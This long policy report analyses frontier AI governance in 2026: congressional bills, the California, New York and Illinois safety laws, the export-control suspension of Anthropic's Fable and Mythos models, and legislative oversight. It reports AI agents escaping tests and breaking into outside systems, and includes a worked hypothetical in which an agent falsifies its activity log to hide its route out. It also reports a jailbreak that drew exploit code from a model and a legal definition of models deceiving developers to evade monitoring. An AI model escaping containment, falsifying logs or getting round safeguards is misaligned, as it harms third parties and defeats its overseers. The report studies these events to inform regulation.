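Other members of Congress would forbid more, or give the power to a different department.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; temporary suspension of a model in an emergency | Commerce Department |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development until a federal agency is in place | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
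| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Companies must keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems | Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Framework for America's AI Future (Warner) | A process for testing and verifying models; a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |

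Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of these in September. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that their pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the pause but not the FRONTIER Act.

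The definition of superintelligence may make the ban too broad or too narrow. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without authorisation in July. The ban would therefore cover existing models if one criterion were enough, but it might cover none if a model had to meet them all. How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly Congress set up and funded a new department, so opponents of AI could prolong it by doing nothing.

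Representative Ted Lieu's kill switch proposal is more modest and would probably be only a small burden on developers, since a company that runs a model on its own servers should be able to turn it off. A kill switch helps only if someone knows there is something to turn off, and in the Medicare case nobody knew for weeks. Senator Mark Warner's framework focuses on testing, which comes earlier, and would have an agency that already writes technical standards lead the work.

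None of these four proposals would compensate victims, but two other bills would let them sue. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would both make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Committees, money and a $600 billion estimate

A House bill normally has to get through a committee before the whole chamber votes on it. The Speaker sent H.R. 9925 to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and either can slow it down. A single committee for AI would help reduce such delays. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues.

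AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light, national rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs AI safeguards.

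The industry has not won pre-emption with this money. It lost the Senate vote by 99 to 1, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year although a large trade association had asked him to veto it. Lobbyists find it easier to stop a bill than to get one passed, because a bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto. This helps companies that want to avoid federal duties, but those that want to override state laws need Congress to pass a bill.

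The industry's main economic argument comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends on three of CCIA's own assumptions, rather than independent findings: that state laws slow adoption considerably, that faster adoption makes the economy more productive, and that the gains show up as taxable income.

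About 94% of the total depends on that chain. If state laws slowed adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the saving would drop to roughly $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 passed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would displace only the few that deal with catastrophic risk and incidents at developers, so it must save much less than $600 billion.

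The president is a bigger obstacle than the cost argument. Trump wants pre-emption, but he has relied on voluntary promises, whereas the FRONTIER Act would impose binding duties. His administration has also opposed state rules that resemble the bill. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican-written bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

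### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. H.R. 9925 expires when the present Congress ends, so a member would have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would work from the party's own framework rather than from Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Trahan's new version, which includes a floor, could make it unnecessary to choose between the two.

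The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator and now wants independently verified federal safety standards. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, which weakens the result as evidence of support for a frontier law. Landes attributes the local votes against data centres mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

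The Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so they need four Republicans. To override a veto they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. In June, when Republicans held the whole federal government, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that even they could not pre-empt state laws without a bipartisan compromise. They need one even more now that they have lost Congress. A federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, might win Trump's signature but would lose many Democrats. A floor, which would allow stricter state rules, might win those Democrats but would probably lose Trump's signature.

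Some members are trying to build that compromise. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group after AI incidents, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. But a caucus is a voluntary association and cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas.

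The year-end defence bill is the AI legislation most likely to pass before January, because Congress passes one every year. As of 1 December, lawmakers were negotiating over provisions to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have filed an amendment, published on GovInfo, on cooperation against AI security risks, but it may not get a vote. The chip provisions would limit who can buy the hardware for frontier models, but would not require American developers to test a model or report one that escaped.

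## What have US states required in the meantime?

Three states have written the main US rules for frontier developers while Congress has argued over whether to override state law. California made the first attempt in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. If a violation harmed someone,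 the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic got some amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

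That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations. The bills differed in how much they required of developers above that threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. He dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audit and the penalties tied to training costs. Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they actually cause harm, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith,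 and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Three similar laws, and one for auditors

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and the risks of models in internal use. The company decides what to write about each, and the California Assembly analysis confirms that the law prescribes no particular standards. The company must follow the framework it publishes, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause without breaking the law, provided that it gave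 its reasons.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)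 Act*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

Illinois also borrowed California's text and added a compulsory audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In September California passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
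|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | State criteria due by January 2028; auditor registry by January 2029 |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Firms that audit AI systems |
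| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Register before selling audits of compliance with state law; meet state criteria to earn an optional official designation |
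| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Loss of designation or registration |
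| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the Department for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the emergency agency for disclosure statements | Government Operations Agency, which can refer auditors to the attorney general |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Neither this audit nor the yearly one in the FRONTIER Act tests whether the framework is any good.

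California, by contrast, will decide who is fit to audit AI but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out this requirement. It does give developers a modest reason to buy an audit, because a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. From 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before selling covered audits, and the public will be able to report auditors' misconduct. Such a registry would be more useful in Illinois than in California, where audits are optional.

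### An agent escapes during a test

Suppose that in February 2028, when all three developer laws are fully in force, a San Francisco developer with $5 billion in revenue tests an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes and breaks into a payroll firm with servers in New York and Chicago. It copies passwords and causes $3 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. The developer finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 February.

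All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
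4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was 0.3% of $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. The agent probably deceived someone if it falsified its activity log to hide its route to the internet, but not obviously if it only found an unguarded route. Even with a falsified log, the state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer probably doesn't have to report the break-in to any of the three states, and none of the laws requires it to warn the payroll firm. Ordinary data-breach laws generally require the business that held people's data to notify them, but it can do so only once it notices the theft.

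The developer could still face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state if it had promised in its published framework to isolate agents during such tests and had not done so. But an attorney general could bring that case only after learning of the break-in.

Now suppose the payroll firm also schedules nurses for a hospital, and the outage leads to a patient's injury. Because the developer lost control of a model and someone was hurt, it must report the incident to New York's financial regulator, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 February, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 22 February. If lives are still in danger, it must also tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 8 February. A first failure to report could cost the developer $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all, about 0.06%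 of its annual revenue.

The three laws have other gaps. If the agent ran on the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, none of them would apply even if the patient died. A developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report the injury, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers. The New York law also depends on where a model is "operating", so a court might have to decide whether an agent that runs on a computer in California operates in New York when it executes commands on a server there.

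SB 1047 would have handled the first version of this case better. Its 72-hour reporting duty covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own, even if no one had been hurt. Aviation safety investigators learn from near misses by studying them closely, but a regulator who hears only about injuries has little chance to do the same. The narrower definition does spare officials many minor reports, and most of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI may have been trivial.

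### Why some companies supported these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed SB 315, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear audit standards and the effect on open-source work. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53. The simplest explanation is that these laws require little new work from such companies, which already had safety frameworks and published reports on their models. The laws also force competitors that had done neither to catch up. And a mild law makes it easier to argue that a state doesn't need a stricter one like SB 1047.

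The California Legislature came close to conceding that SB 53 merely wrote existing practice into law. In the law's findings, it noted that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", and gave inconsistent and insufficient reporting as its reason to act. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law in effect lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

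That is about right for the frameworks, but the laws add more elsewhere. A company can no longer quietly stop publishing its framework, and it must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on critical safety risks and report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. If an employee in California shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Illinois audit goes further than most companies had gone on their own.

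### When a false statement becomes an offence

Supporters of compulsory publication argue that it gives the state something to check. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and New York and Illinois copied the prohibition. A developer might, for example, promise in its framework that test agents have no route to the internet when its safety team knows that they do. Before 2026, California would have had to bring that case under general consumer protection law and show that the promise was likely to mislead the public. Now the false statement is itself a violation, and so is the failure to follow the framework.

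Companies can still make vague promises, though the wording of New York's law may limit this slightly. The law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York Department of Financial Services can also write regulations, so it could require more detail without a new law.

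The first known complaint under SB 53 centered on unclear wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the framework's rules were ambiguous, the company should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

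By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The law is less than a year old, so it is too early to conclude that it is ineffective, but California brought its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in under older laws. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### Can a state supervise a frontier developer?

None of the agencies that will receive these reports has AI as its main job. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, but it has useful experience because it has required them since 2017 to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, so they can hire specialists without competing for tax money. The California Senate Appropriations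 Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the auditor scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. The state would have to recruit from the same small group of people as developers, who pay far more.

Outside auditors could make up for some of this lack of expertise, but they depend on the companies too. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 of free computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on State Senator Jerry McNerney's website. The investigators used an OpenAI model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. SB 813, which McNerney wrote, lets designated auditors accept payment at market rates, and the state will have to decide in its criteria whether they may also accept free computing. A ban might leave a non-profit unable to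 afford an investigation.

A state's power over developers elsewhere is also uncertain. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, even on farms in other states, so a state can set conditions for products sold within its borders. That ruling gives California less support for regulating a model that a developer in Texas tests in Texas and never sells. The EU has the same difficulty with unreleased models. A state penalty would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American assets for a court to seize.

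SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it does not cover risks from lawful federal activity. A company could therefore have fewer duties under state law when it works for the Pentagon than when it sells the same model to a bank.

### Patchwork or laboratory?

Levi and colleagues, at Skadden, see the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states and nationwide. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

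For frontier developers, the texts of the laws support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same compute threshold, revenue test and definition of a critical incident. A company can satisfy all three by reporting every incident within 72 hours and having one audit a year. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, and Illinois can do the same if the federal rule includes comparable audits.

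The patchwork complaint is stronger for AI law in general than for the frontier laws. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also expected inconsistent rules to hurt small businesses most. That is plausible for a law on chatbots or hiring software, but a start-up that has never trained a model with 10^26 operations has no duties under the three frontier laws.

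Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, answered Schruers on the panel by calling the states "laboratories of democracy". He argued that they can try different approaches and Congress can copy what works. Fiefia wrote HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House opposed in February. The bill would also have protected employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

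The states have done little to try different rules or measure their results. Similar laws weaken the objection that companies face a patchwork of state rules, but they also leave less to learn from comparing states. The differences worth studying are the Illinois audits and the deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from 72 hours to 15 days. Researchers will struggle to see the effects of even these differences, because the incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish its first anonymised summary of the reports by January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

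Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The federal risks would include an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one state and breaks into a company in another. By his reasoning, a state law on frontier models is a stopgap until Congress acts, and he told the panel that he was not confident Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Utah lawmakers are now discussing whether to make audits compulsory and how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.

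## How is frontier AI governed where no legislature has passed a law for it?

The federal government has no statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 it used export law to take two of them off the market within hours. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

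On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

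### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found one that made Fable point out flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

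The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one exploit. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting a capability that they could already get from a Chinese model.

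Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government has not published any evidence for its own version, and its motives came under suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were still in court over it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, though. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), but did not order it to, as they did with Anthropic.

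### Is using a model an export?

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge away from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes rules listing what needs a licence. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

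Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and named no such use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Both provisions require an export, which the law defines broadly. If a company in Boston gives controlled source code to a Dutch engineer at the next desk, it has made a "deemed export" to the Netherlands. But an engineer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not its code or weights. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also doesn't count the release of finished software as a deemed export, even though a patient expert can reverse-engineer the source code.

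The government's best reply is probably to cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That could justify banning those answers, but hardly unrelated uses of Fable, such as help with a tax form. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

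### How the 18 days ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system meant to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

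Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. An official can use a licence requirement to get major concessions from a company whose main product is switched off, without any public standard for how much to ask.

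Those affected had few ways to challenge the order. Anthropic could have applied for licences or sued, but it complied and negotiated. One of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, did sue. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

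As a result, no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Legion might have struggled anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to argue instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur, but a plaintiff still has to pursue the case.

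### The view from The Hague

Foreign governments had less say than Legion did. Two members of the Dutch parliament from the party D66 sent their government questions on 17 June. Aerdts (2026) replied on 31 August, two months after the controls had ended. Her reply, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, confirmed that the Netherlands had received no warning, that Europeans had lost access without any say or means of appeal, and that no European model was as good.

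She thought the direct damage to Dutch companies was small because many other capable models remained available. That is a fair assessment of June, and she acknowledged that a similar order could hurt more in future. Her answers about preparation were less reassuring. The government would discuss its plans for a cut-off with parliament only in confidence. Members asked it to reconsider its refusal to put public money into a large European computing centre, but it said it still wanted the market to finance such centres in full. It has shown interest, with reservations, in joining a Franco-German project to build frontier systems.

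In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The evidence supports him, since the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. But a Dutch hospital that relied on Fable would have lost access whatever the intent, and the government could deliberately cut off allies in the same way.

### A voluntary process with a threat behind it

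Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a gentler method. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, whose official title is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a review of new models before release:

1. The National Security Agency and other bodies design a classified test of how well a model can hack. A model that scores high enough is a "covered frontier model".
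2. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Every step in the order requires the developer's consent, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* cites a clause stating that the order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

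Unlike a compute threshold, this test would catch a small but dangerous model. But it covers hacking but not biology, and because it is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold makes sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short, and that the order provides no new money. The Treasury Department was supposed to lead a new clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws within 30 days but had not specifically requested funds for it.

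The June letter changed what "voluntary" means here. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer might reasonably conclude that it has to cooperate, though cooperation had not protected Anthropic. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, points out that both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release.

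An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

In October 2026 Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can get departments to work together and make sure the president hears about problems. But Congress did not create the post, so it gives him no new power to inspect or fine developers. Giving the job to an intelligence chief also weakens democratic control, because much of his work is secret and only a few members of Congress regularly see it.

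### Britain tests without a statute

Britain relies on expert testing that developers agree to, rather than on orders. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before release. It worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Developers get skilled testers without paying for them, and ministers learn about upcoming models.

The institute cannot require companies to give it access to a model or stop them from releasing one, so its access depends on good relations with them. This gives it some reason to be tactful about what it finds. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government has not introduced a bill to provide it.

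### China regulates by ministry

China has no general AI law either, but its ministries can write binding rules without a legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect that August, four months after the draft, whereas the EU took about three years to produce the AI Act.

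The strict draft would have required providers to guarantee that their models' output was true and accurate. Companies and academics objected to much of the draft, and officials relaxed this rule in response, though they did not have to. The final text requires only that providers take effective steps to improve accuracy.

A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under guidance from 2024, the company must test its model on at least 300 questions drawn from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Many of these questions concern politics, since the guidance lists threats to "core socialist values" first among the risks.

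Chinese developers thus need a kind of approval that no American developer needs, but it mainly covers what a model tells the public. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. They wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during an internal test in Hangzhou, much as California's reporting rule didn't cover OpenAI's agents. Chinese criminal and cybersecurity law might still apply. A company can challenge a regulator's individual decision in court, but it can't ask a Chinese court to strike down the measures, and voters can't replace the officials who wrote them.

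### What legislators can do without a new law

A parliament that has passed no law on frontier AI can still question those who hold power, though how much it learns depends on whether they are required to answer.

Six days after Lutnick's letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. The four included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who have written frontier AI bills. The members asked twelve questions, including whether other public models could do the same things as Fable and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They requested a response by 26 June. The department does not appear to have published one, and a letter from four members cannot compel it to.

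The July hearing got further, because a witness before a committee has to give some answer. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He revealed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order as they review licence applications, and said that no such review was required. Five weeks after the decision took effect, members thus learned in outline how it had been made.

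Members of Congress also had leverage over BIS through its budget. BIS wanted its enforcement budget to grow from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Congress could make part of the increase conditional on published criteria for "is informed" letters. That might be easier than passing a statute on frontier AI, because Congress has to pass spending laws every year anyway.

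Legislators find it harder to question companies than officials, because companies don't depend on the legislature for their budgets. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, but little from it has become public. From January, Democratic committee chairs will decide whether to back such inquiries with subpoenas.

Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach at a hearing in October. Parliamentary scrutiny of the case brought out the hour-by-hour documents and the police's admission that they had not investigated. The American inquiries have produced less, although much of what emerged in Australia concerned the Australian government. This scrutiny was not the only reason the government announced a regulator in November, since a breach of the national health insurer's website would have embarrassed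 any government into acting.

In Britain the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By convention the government must reply to such a report, but it need not agree, and no bill has followed so far. A British committee can be more forceful with someone who is in Britain than with someone who stays abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. The committee then learned that the head of a small American software company, who had obtained internal Facebook documents through a lawsuit, was visiting London. Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel, and the committee got the documents and published them.

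### Who tells legislators what to ask?

Kessler's testimony shows why technical advice matters. He told the committee that the government assesses the risks of frontier models itself, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that researchers from the centre had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both statements may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. But a committee member with a good adviser could have asked Kessler what the centre had found before 12 June, and whether it had tried the Amazon technique on any other model.

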